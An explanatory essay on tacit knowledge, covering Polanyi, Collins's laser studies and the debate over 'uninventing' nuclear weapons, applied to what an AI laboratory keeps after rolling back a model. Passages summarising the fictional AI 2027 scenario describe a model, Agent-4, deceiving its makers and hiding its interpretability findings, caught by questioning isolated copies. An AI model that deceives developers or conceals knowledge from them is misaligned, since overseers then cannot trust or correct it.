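# Tacit knowledge in AI research teams and whether it can be lost or unlearned

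## What tacit knowledge is and why rolling back a model does not erase it

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that a person or group uses but has not put into words, code or diagrams, and perhaps could not. Explicit knowledge is in a form that people can store and copy without its author, such as papers, code, logs and settings. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi drew the distinction in the mid-twentieth century, and sociologists later used it to explain why laboratories often fail to repeat each other's work from published accounts. Some sociologists also argued that a technology can be partly "uninvented" if its practitioners stop practising, with nuclear weapons as their main example.

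A similar question arises if a company trains a new AI model, uses it for some months to speed up its own research, and then withdraws it and returns to an earlier one. The staff remember what they saw, but whether they could repeat the fast research without the model depends on how much of the know-how they learned and what kind it was.

### What a rollback changes

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model from data. The program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve its predictions. Engineers watch the "loss", a measure of how wrong the predictions still are. At intervals, the program saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint, an ordinary file that engineers can copy exactly and load again a year later. Rollback means withdrawing a newer model and returning to an earlier checkpoint. This reliably restores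 the earlier weights, but it does not erase what people learned from working with the newer model.

Rollback matters most after an accelerated run, a period in which research agents do most of the work of improving AI, faster than staff can follow step by step. Research agents are AI systems that write code, run experiments and read the results. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, includes both an accelerated run and a rollback, though it is not evidence about real laboratories. In one of its endings, a company called OpenBrain suspects its newest model, Agent-4, of deceiving its makers. The company shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and builds a more transparent successor, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. According to a footnote, OpenBrain enlists Agent-4's help in training Safer-1 because research now moves too fast for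 unassisted people to keep up. Presumably some of what Agent-4 could do passes into Safer-1 this way, and shutting down Agent-4 would not remove it.

A laboratory can hold know-how in four places. The first is people's memories, such as an engineer's memory of which change fixed a failing run. The second is a team's working habits, such as who checks whose results and whom people call at night when a run breaks. The third is written records and code, including any code the withdrawn model wrote. The fourth is the models themselves, because a model that can diagnose a failing run has that ability in its weights, whether or not anyone on the staff can do the same.

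Rollback removes only what is in the newer model's weights. The laboratory must decide separately whether to withdraw the records too, and doing so takes a good deal of sorting because code the model wrote may by then be mixed with everyone else's. The laboratory cannot remove what people have learned, and it can end a team's habits only by disbanding the team.

Know-how also moves between these places. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a technique used in DNA fingerprinting and much other biological research. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Later a machine for it became standard equipment, and a laboratory needed only someone trained to use it. Research agents could have a similar effect on AI research. But unlike the machine, which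 replaced a skill some technician once had, a research agent may have skills that nobody in the laboratory ever had, and this difference matters for rollback.

### Polanyi's idea

"There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*. The standard example is the cyclist, who keeps upright without being able to say how and may even hold a quite wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, supplied the correct theory. To recover from a lean of angle *a* at speed *v*, the cyclist should steer into a curve, on the side of the lean, whose radius *r* satisfies

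*r* ∝ *v*² / *a*

Nobody learns to ride from this formula. It is true, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A skilled person attends to the whole performance (focal awareness) while relying on many small cues and movements without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). A pianist who starts attending to each finger's movements can become unable to continue playing. Asking experts what they do often gets a poor answer for the same reason, because the question shifts their attention to things they normally rely on without attending to.

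A laboratory may not be able to find out everything its staff have kept by asking them, because people may know more than they can report. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. Researchers who spend months working with a fast research system might pick up cues in the same way, and an exit interview would not reveal them.

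But people may also have learned less than they were shown. Polanyi insists that a teacher cannot hand over a skill, because the pupil has to discover part of it through his own effort, which is why medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Staff who watched agents do the work may never have made that effort.

Records are limited for the same reason. Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge depends on someone who understands it tacitly, just as a driving manual depends on a reader who practises in a car. A complete set of logs from an accelerated run would therefore be much more useful to people who already train models than to anyone else.

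### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge into three kinds. He is more interested in how skills spread between groups than in what goes on in one person's mind.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could share in words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that someone else needs it. In model training, an example is a setting that an engineer changed by hand halfway through a run and never logged, though one sentence would be enough to explain it.

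Somatic tacit knowledge is what people learn through their own practice, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The closest equivalent in model training is a feel for when a loss curve looks wrong, before it triggers an alarm. This is more like reading a lung X-ray than cycling, but engineers also learn it through practice.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's shared way of working. A team that trains models shares a sense of which results to trust, including which improvements usually vanish on a second attempt and how odd a number has to be before someone stops the run. Collins uses the example of a master baker. He argues that a machine can take over much of the baker's work but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community.

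In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, he says that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, while nobody can at present foresee how collective knowledge would. He adds that all three usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who knows. (Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, apply the same scheme to machine-learning papers.)

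Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins infers a collective fact from evidence that concerns only social interaction between people. The dispute matters when a laboratory breaks up a team. If a sense of which results to trust belongs to the group, the breakup destroys something that no former member has. If it is only a set of similar habits in separate people, each of them takes a usable share to the next job.

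### The TEA laser

Collins built the scheme late in his career. He made his name much earlier with evidence from *The TEA Set* (1974), for which he followed a group of physicists trying to copy a new laser.

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work above about half an atmosphere. At higher pressures the electric discharge that feeds energy into the gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. Origin used pulses too short for an arc to build up and sent the discharge across the axis of the beam, hence the name "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

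In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Success was easy to judge, because a TEA laser either produces a beam or does not. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam of a good one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

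The British groups learned little more from written sources than that the TEA laser existed. Most first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A journal article followed in June, with more detail but not enough to build from. A considerable literature had grown up by the time Collins wrote, but he had still met nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. One group built what was, as far as its members could see, an exact copy of a working laser, but they gave up when it did not work and they could not tell why.

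Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by sending someone to work there. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved a person moving temporarily. A single visit was often not enough, and groups that failed after returning home telephoned or visited again. The source's experience also mattered. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser, and Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

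The successful groups did not understand their own machines, which was part of the difficulty. A physicist at Origin recognised only from past experience that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (its resistance to sudden changes of current), which people then thought insignificant. Advice from a successful group could also be wrong. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins reckoned that the group that tried to follow the equations could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

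They did not talk much, because they were competitors. Nobody refused a visit outright, but hosts answered visitors' questions and volunteered nothing else. One said he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

### The weakness of arguing from failed copies

Researchers have since used the pattern Collins found as a test for tacit knowledge. If a competent group fails with the published account and the equipment, but succeeds after spending time with people who have already succeeded, researchers infer that the group learned something tacit that the documents lacked.

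The last step is a problem because the documents may have lacked something that anyone could have written down. In Collins's best-known detail from the laser study, the missing information was only that one wire had to be short. A builder who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. A builder who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

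Collins has come to accept much of this. In his reply to reviewers he wrote that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. In 1974 he reported that the early articles were little more than claims to priority, and that some respondents thought them more misleading than helpful, but in the 2021 interview he said that the journals had contained very good information. The earlier account is the better evidence, since he gave it while the interviews were fresh. It also makes the inference weaker, because if the papers contained so little, the failures mainly show that information was missing. A footnote in the 1974 study mentions a newer article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university group was building a laser from it, though the group began by telephoning the authors. This attempt could have helped show whether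 builders had lacked information or skill, but Collins did not yet know whether it would succeed.

An attempt to copy a result can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, expressed as a quality factor, Q. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside that group had got much above 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow and left a crystal behind. Over three weeks, the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of suspending it and reached 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, the Russian checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had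 told them.

He came back in 1999 with a different piece, and after another week of work the joint team passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group reportedly repeated the measurement soon afterwards at Stanford, without a Russian present. The lessons can again be stated in one sentence. The Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to pump out the air for half as long on trial runs, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days before trusting a result.

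The difficulty is still real. Before the transfer, nobody knew which sentence to write. An experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, the expert has stopped noticing some of them, and the learner does not know what to ask. An AI laboratory that asked a departing engineer to write everything down would have the same problem. But the objection does affect how permanent a loss would be, because knowledge that is only relational can come back through one good conversation or a lucky experiment. A claim that a technology has become unrecoverable therefore needs stronger evidence than a few failed copies. Economists have had related doubts about the vocabulary itself. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers economists a sceptic's guide to the term "tacit knowledge" and proposes a more coherent replacement.

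### Forgetting, unlearning and never having known

If a laboratory cannot do after a rollback what it did before, there are three possible reasons, and from outside they look the same.

The staff may have forgotten how to do the work because they stopped doing it for long enough that the skill faded. Rollback alone does not cause such a break, because researchers who go on training models with an older assistant are still practising most of what they know.

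A laboratory may also unlearn on purpose, by closing a project, withdrawing its records and moving people to other work. People can't forget on instruction, so the laboratory can only change who works together and what records they can use, then wait for their memories to fade. "Machine unlearning", which means removing particular information from a model, doesn't change what the staff know.

The remaining possibility is that the knowledge never reached a human. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks and has hidden this from the staff. The staff discover this by asking isolated copies of the model, saved a week apart, the same questions and finding contradictions in their answers. If OpenBrain had deleted every copy first, its researchers would not have retained the knowledge, because they never had it. Even if the agents in an accelerated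 run reported everything, they might work too fast for anyone to absorb it. Staff who had read the reports would then be like the man who had all the details of the laser but had never built one.

Their one advantage over people starting from nothing would be knowing that the thing could be done. A physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser to work took so much patience that nobody would persist without knowing that it could work. "Once you know it will go," the physicist said, "you can do it." That knowledge is entirely explicit and can be stated in a few words, and withdrawing the records would not remove it.

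To find out which of the three has happened, a laboratory would have to test what its staff can do unaided on the day it withdraws the model, and again months later. If they fail the first test, the know-how was in the model or the records. If they pass the first and fail the second, they have forgotten, and only the laboratory's own decisions can show whether anyone intended them to. The first test is necessary because a later failure alone could mean either that staff lost the skill or that they never had it.

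## Nuclear weapons: the argument that a technology can be uninvented

The best-known claim that people could lose a whole technology concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if everyone stopped designing and making these weapons for long enough, later engineers would have to reinvent them in part, even if they had the old drawings. Most strategists believed that nuclear weapons could not be uninvented. A group of Harvard scholars had compared their discovery to that of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

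Explicit knowledge stored in many places will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and pass it on, usually by working side by side. If making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody makes them for long enough (MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations), that knowledge may be lost when the last people who had it die. Their successors would still have textbooks, diagrams and perhaps some old weapons, but could not simply copy from them. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why re-creating a tacit skill should be easier than creating it the first time. They mention archaeologists who have taught themselves to make flint tools and believe they have recovered the lost skill, but cannot be sure that they strike the stone as their ancestors did.

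Most of the argument follows from the meaning of "tacit", but the premise that nuclear weapons work depends on tacit knowledge needs evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew theirs from the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and the experience of countries that tried to build nuclear weapons after the United States had. They did not measure how fast the knowledge would fade or address whether a worldwide halt was likely or desirable.

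### What the founders of Los Alamos expected

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its first recruits heard five lectures that already contained the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Some leading physicists thought little remained to be done apart from producing the nuclear material, which was other people's job. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

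Part of the growth came from a decision to purify one of the materials on site. Much of the rest came from work the physicists had assumed would be routine. They had expected the military to supply one major component nearly ready-made, but ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their skill in handling very small samples. On one problem outside nuclear physics, some of the world's most gifted physicists made slow progress with formal mathematics until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of such problems, supplied the simple intuitions they lacked.

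All this shows that knowing the nuclear physics was not enough, but the rest was not necessarily tacit, because metallurgists and engineers might have had the answers in their own handbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They think the history suggests otherwise, but concede that historians had not studied it with this question in mind. Los Alamos also had nothing to copy, so its difficulties are a poor guide to those a team with full records would face.

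### What the designers said

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers worked with computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they did not think the programs had absorbed their skill. One said that the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive energy "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes a program gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood. Designers therefore had to judge which parts of the output to believe, and whether a change in a material or the age of a component mattered.

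A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to acquire enough of that judgement to be useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976; another put the number nearer seventy. One designer tried to put all of this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Junior designers learned by working with senior ones, who checked their results, and colleagues reviewed every design extensively before it went into production. Some of the skill therefore belonged to the laboratory's way of working, much as Collins describes collective tacit knowledge, although Turner could reply that each senior designer had a good deal of it.

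The factories depended on judgement too. Production workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications, and when a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

The designers had a reason to stress tacit knowledge. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and if only judgement trained by testing could keep the weapons reliable, the tests had to go on. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have gained from claiming that their programs were sufficient. This is a fair answer, but the testimony has another weakness. The interviewees were mostly senior people who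 had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small changes can have large effects. By their own account, simpler weapons are less sensitive to such changes. Their testimony is therefore good evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal, but much weaker evidence about making a first, crude weapon.

### Trying to copy an earlier weapon

Later programmes are more direct evidence on whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented, because a country with a detailed description of a working weapon was in roughly the same position as engineers who open the archive after a long hiatus. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the better-documented programmes are as follows.

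| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Close contact with people from an earlier programme | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the first. But each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually a much larger job than designing the weapon, and some worked with far less money and urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates therefore do not show how long the design work takes. The difficulties the teams had are more informative than the total time they took.

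The Soviet team had documents from the American bomb project but none of the people who had worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the first American bomb. In the second half of 1945 the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They had begun their own design but thought it safer to copy one that worked. The project had Stalin's highest priority and still took four years. Khariton had to explain why he needed as many as seventy people for the first design centre, and he eventually needed many times that number.

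Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the papers were incomplete, since the team had to allow for mistakes or deliberate falsehoods in them and would have checked everything anyway. Caution doesn't explain the trouble with production as easily. The physicists had little manufacturing experience, and in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run production. The finished device was "very close" to the American one, with minor differences. The stolen papers and an official history that the American government had published in 1945 did give the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

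China had some personal contact with Soviet specialists but learned little from it. Their Chinese colleagues remembered the two weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The visitors were even less forthcoming than the physicists who had guarded their lead in building the TEA laser. When they left in 1960 they shredded their papers, but the Chinese could still read some useful data in them.

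### The British, who had been there

British scientists, several of them refugees from fascism, were the first to make a serious case that an atomic bomb was feasible. More than twenty British scientists later worked at Los Alamos, spread widely across the laboratory's divisions, and a few had central roles. In 1946 an American law ended the collaboration. The British had agreed to leave their written records behind, so when they began their own project in 1947, they had to rely on what they remembered.

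The project's leaders decided to copy the American plutonium weapon. Veterans of Los Alamos helped compile "a working manual" from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain most of the original work. Fuchs was especially useful. His memory was outstanding because spying had given him a reason to learn what everyone else was doing. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken papers out of the laboratory.

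The manual clearly listed the weapon's components and explained its principle, but its writers were much less sure how to make the components. The mission had no members in some parts of the laboratory, and even those who knew exactly what a component should be like had often not seen how the Americans arrived at it. They remembered some convenient tricks for handling plutonium, but their grasp of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and nobody knew how to make some of the basic foundry equipment.

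Problems also arose in areas where the team had felt confident. For one assembly job, the engineers often had to invent techniques, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they could perform them reliably. In 1944 planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The last year before the test was a "frantic race against time", and the team solved some serious problems only at the end. The intended copy had taken five years, two more than the original.

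Missing tacit knowledge explains only part of those five years. Some of the delay came from repeating experiments whose detailed results had stayed at Los Alamos, although a few files would have given the British the same information. Other government bodies were also reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money to spend on producing nuclear material. The rest of the delay came from not knowing how to do things that Americans in other divisions had learned to do, and MacKenzie and Spinardi have no way to tell how much of the delay this caused.

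The comparison with the Soviet Union is also inconclusive. If people carry much more knowledge than papers can, the British, who had twenty experienced people, should have finished sooner than the Soviet team, which had only papers. Instead, the British took a year longer. Stalin's priorities probably explain this, but the comparison still provides little evidence of how much the experienced people helped.

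The British weapon was also not a copy in the end. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the team found it could not duplicate the American design, but their own account suggests that the team chose not to. The Americans had assembled their weapon on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight, but then worried about an accident during that step. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly changed the design, and in 1951 the team changed it again, to a version that was less tolerant of imperfect manufacture. Members of the team had wanted to keep "the safe feeling" of making something known to work. Because of the new requirement, they instead had to repeat calculations for a weapon nobody had built and decide which imperfections mattered. A list of the original's components could not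 help much with that.

The British case is the closest historical parallel to an AI laboratory after a rollback. The laboratory's staff would know roughly what the accelerated run had produced, and each would have followed some part of it. If the laboratory had also withdrawn the records, they would have to write a manual from memory, as the British did. They would presumably also face changed requirements early, because they would be starting from an older model and perhaps using different data or newer chips. They would be worse off than the British in one respect, because the members of the British mission had done their share of the work at Los Alamos themselves rather than just reading reports of it.

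### Livermore, Pakistan and Iraq

The Livermore case comes closest to removing the problem of material, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock. In September 1952, Edward Teller's supporters got the second weapons laboratory they had wanted. It began with about forty people from Berkeley, including some twenty recent physics PhDs, and few of the new staff had designed a nuclear weapon. With the right clearance they could read anything Los Alamos had written, but it was harder to talk to the people who had written it, because staff there resented Teller's criticism of their laboratory.

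Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing, and staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep but were too slow to stop their rivals from Los Alamos photographing it. A test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened, and others began to trust Livermore as a design organisation only in 1956.

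In Dennis's telling, Livermore's failures are an excellent example of competent people failing for lack of tacit knowledge, even with full access to the documents. But they may show only that new designs often fail, since Livermore's leaders had deliberately chosen an approach that Los Alamos had not used. The foreign programmes make this reading more likely. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every one of them succeeded in its first test, with or without help from an earlier team, and they admit that this counts against a strong version of their argument. It seems that a cautious team could make up for missing skill before the test if it was willing to spend years and employ thousands of people.

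Pakistan would be the clearest case of copying a weapon from documents if the facts were certain. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master an essential part of it. One official remarked that having a cookbook does not mean you can make the cake the first time. China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, according to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution. If so, a shortage of material cannot explain all of the delay, which would make Pakistan a considerably stronger example. However, a source told MacKenzie and Spinardi privately that the account of the Pakistani programme was doubtful, and they lacked the information to settle the question.

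Iraq shows how far a country can get by buying what earlier programmes had to make. By the time its programme began in the mid-1970s, computers, software and specialised machines could do much of the work that had taken skill in the 1940s. Iraq had ample money and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five designs, each an improvement on the one before, but Iraq had not settled on a practical one. One assessment called the lack of skilled personnel Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel".

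Here too, other causes contributed. Israel had bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced the programme to obtain its fissile material in a harder way, and experts disagreed about how close it had come to a weapon. The inspectors may have missed things, and the progress reports they seized may have exaggerated, as reports to sponsors often do. Still, the Iraqis had obtained nearly everything that money could buy and were short of people who knew how to use it. Dennis adds that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged them partly because they assumed Iraq would start from what other countries had already achieved, when its engineers were repeating much of the work of the Manhattan Project.

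### What would survive a hiatus

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that a hiatus would return the world to 1942, mainly because people would still know that nuclear weapons work. That knowledge alone changed what governments were willing to attempt. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945, when the American bombs, and the threat Soviet leaders saw in them, made it a national priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to succeed, and China's in 1964 had a similar effect on poorer countries. Knowing that a device could work also kept the builders of helium-neon lasers going. Such knowledge seems very unlikely to disappear in any hiatus that leaves libraries intact.

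The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of how much such knowledge may matter. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less at this stage than in making a first atomic bomb. But the Americans had also been delayed by political opposition and by doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, which later countries did not have to wonder about.

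Related skills would also survive a hiatus in weapons work. Nuclear power stations employ people who handle and model some of the same materials, and parts of the arms industry use other relevant techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no documented case of a weapons programme benefiting from reactor design, perhaps because separate groups usually did the two jobs. Dennis, however, thinks that India and Israel drew on their civilian programmes. If training frontier AI models were banned, the pool of people with related skills would be very large, because a great many engineers would still be training smaller models.

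Past programmes may, however, have done more than was necessary to build a bomb. All the well-documented ones were meant to produce an arsenal that could be continually improved, and a group content with a crude weapon might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued forcefully in the 1970s that it would. He later co-authored an assessment that gave more weight to the difficulty of finding experienced people. No such group is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the question open.

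After these concessions, they argue only that the need for tacit knowledge causes delay. They compare it to friction, which slows a programme down and gives others time to notice it. Dennis, writing from an intelligence analyst's perspective, similarly concludes that a country without the knowledge will fail more often early on, spend more and take longer, but will probably succeed if it is determined. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) gives the fading of tacit knowledge an even smaller role, as one of several changes that together "unmake" a weapons complex, along with the unravelling of its materials and institutions and new arrangements for governing what is left.

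### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began an experiment that seems to directly refute the argument that nuclear weapons can be uninvented. It asked a few young physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons to design one from published sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an "Nth" country would follow the first few nuclear powers. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started part-time, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. All three had earned their PhDs in 1964, in branches of physics that had little to do with weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore chose them for their ignorance of the subject.

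*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out rules that show how seriously the laboratory took the risk of experts giving things away. The three could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a raised eyebrow revealed that they were on the right track. The committee answered their questions and volunteered nothing. W. J. Frank, who introduced the briefing, compared its members to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but does not mention that the tourist is driving the other way.

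By December 1966 the three had a final design, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing the reports. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the result of an imaginary test, and the committee baked them a cake with "Welcome to the Club" on it. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that Dobson remembered hearing that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

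MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that a new designer needed five years to become useful, but three beginners with a library produced a credible simple design in less than three years, without ever discussing with an expert whether they were right. The beginners said they had found the work easier than the physicists of 1943 because they knew that a bomb could be built and had two decades of published research to read. Both advantages would survive a hiatus in weapons design, which seriously weakens part of the uninvention argument.

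Frank placed the three physicists in the top quartile of American PhDs, though, and doubted that just any three could have produced the design. More importantly, nobody asked them to build anything. To keep attention on design, the organisers left out the production of nuclear material and "ruled out" problems of engineering and fabrication. Those problems had held up the Soviet and British teams, even though both already had a design that worked. When the three needed a calculation or an experiment, they wrote a request and the laboratory's staff carried it out. The staff had to keep to published techniques, but they could hardly set aside the skill they had gained from doing such work for a living. According to the National Security Archive, the final design apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but Fuchs's description had also seemed detailed enough, and the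 teams that used it still had trouble building the bomb.

The experiment tested designing a weapon, so its result is compatible with everything that went wrong in the attempts to build one. Designing and building are less separate in AI research, because the code that specifies a training run also carries it out, and anyone with the code and enough computers can start the run. But they still need someone who can tell, three weeks in, whether the results are going wrong and what to change. Dobson and Selden had a related difficulty even on paper, and said that a major part of the problem had been coming up with the right questions.

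They also could not tell for themselves whether they had succeeded. They submitted the final design in December 1966 and waited until April for the laboratory to tell them it would have worked. Nobody built or exploded the device, so the verdict rested on the judgement of the laboratory's experienced designers.

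## Nuclear laboratories after testing ended: what was lost and what changed

In September 1992 Congress stopped American nuclear explosive tests, three months after the government had cancelled all its orders for new nuclear weapons. At the Nevada test site, physicists and engineers left equipment for the next tests hanging above the desert floor. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the halt might bring about part of what they had predicted. Each year there would be fewer designers who had followed a weapon through to a full test, but someone would still have to decide whether changes in an ageing weapon mattered. They asked whether explicit knowledge would be enough to make those decisions, and how long tacit knowledge would last.

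### Stockpile stewardship

The laboratories still had to certify every year that each type of weapon in the arsenal (there were seven in 2006) was safe and would work. In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a programme called stockpile stewardship to let them do this without nuclear test explosions. Staff inspect and test parts of stored weapons, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and use the results, along with data from past nuclear tests, to check computer simulations.

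The idea of keeping nuclear weapons reliable without testing came partly from the laboratories' own directors, who had opposed a test ban. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, later interviewed ten people who had attended a two-day meeting in May 1993. He recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the directors came to ask the energy secretary for more tests, and that the meeting went badly for them. On the second afternoon, one of them said they could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they had the same resources as before. The resulting programme's annual budget began at $4.5 billion and had passed $8 billion by about 2015. The money paid for some of the world's fastest supercomputers and its most powerful laser.

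Under stewardship, designers had to judge whether old weapons still worked. They had seldom needed to do this during the Cold War, because the laboratories usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who broke with his laboratory by supporting a test ban, wanted factories to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs. Russia did something close to this. Kidder objected to the American programme, in which weapons changed a little each time the laboratories refurbished them and scientists had to judge whether the changes were harmless.

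Older designers worried that their successors would trust the simulations without knowing where they failed. One told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgement is good. The older designers had learned to use the codes by predicting the result of a test, firing the device and finding out how far off they were. After enough tests, they knew which parts of a prediction to discount. Designers who have only compared simulations with each other have never had their predictions corrected by a test.

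The laser at Livermore's National Ignition Facility provides some correction, because its users can compare predicted results with real ones. The Department of Energy complained in 2012 that the laser's shots were not producing the energy that the codes predicted. The facility's former director had forecast that by the end of 2012 a shot would produce more energy than the laser put in, but this did not happen until December 2022. These errors show that experts can be confident in a simulation of related physics and be mistaken for years, although they do not show that the weapons codes are wrong, because a laser shot is very different from a weapon.

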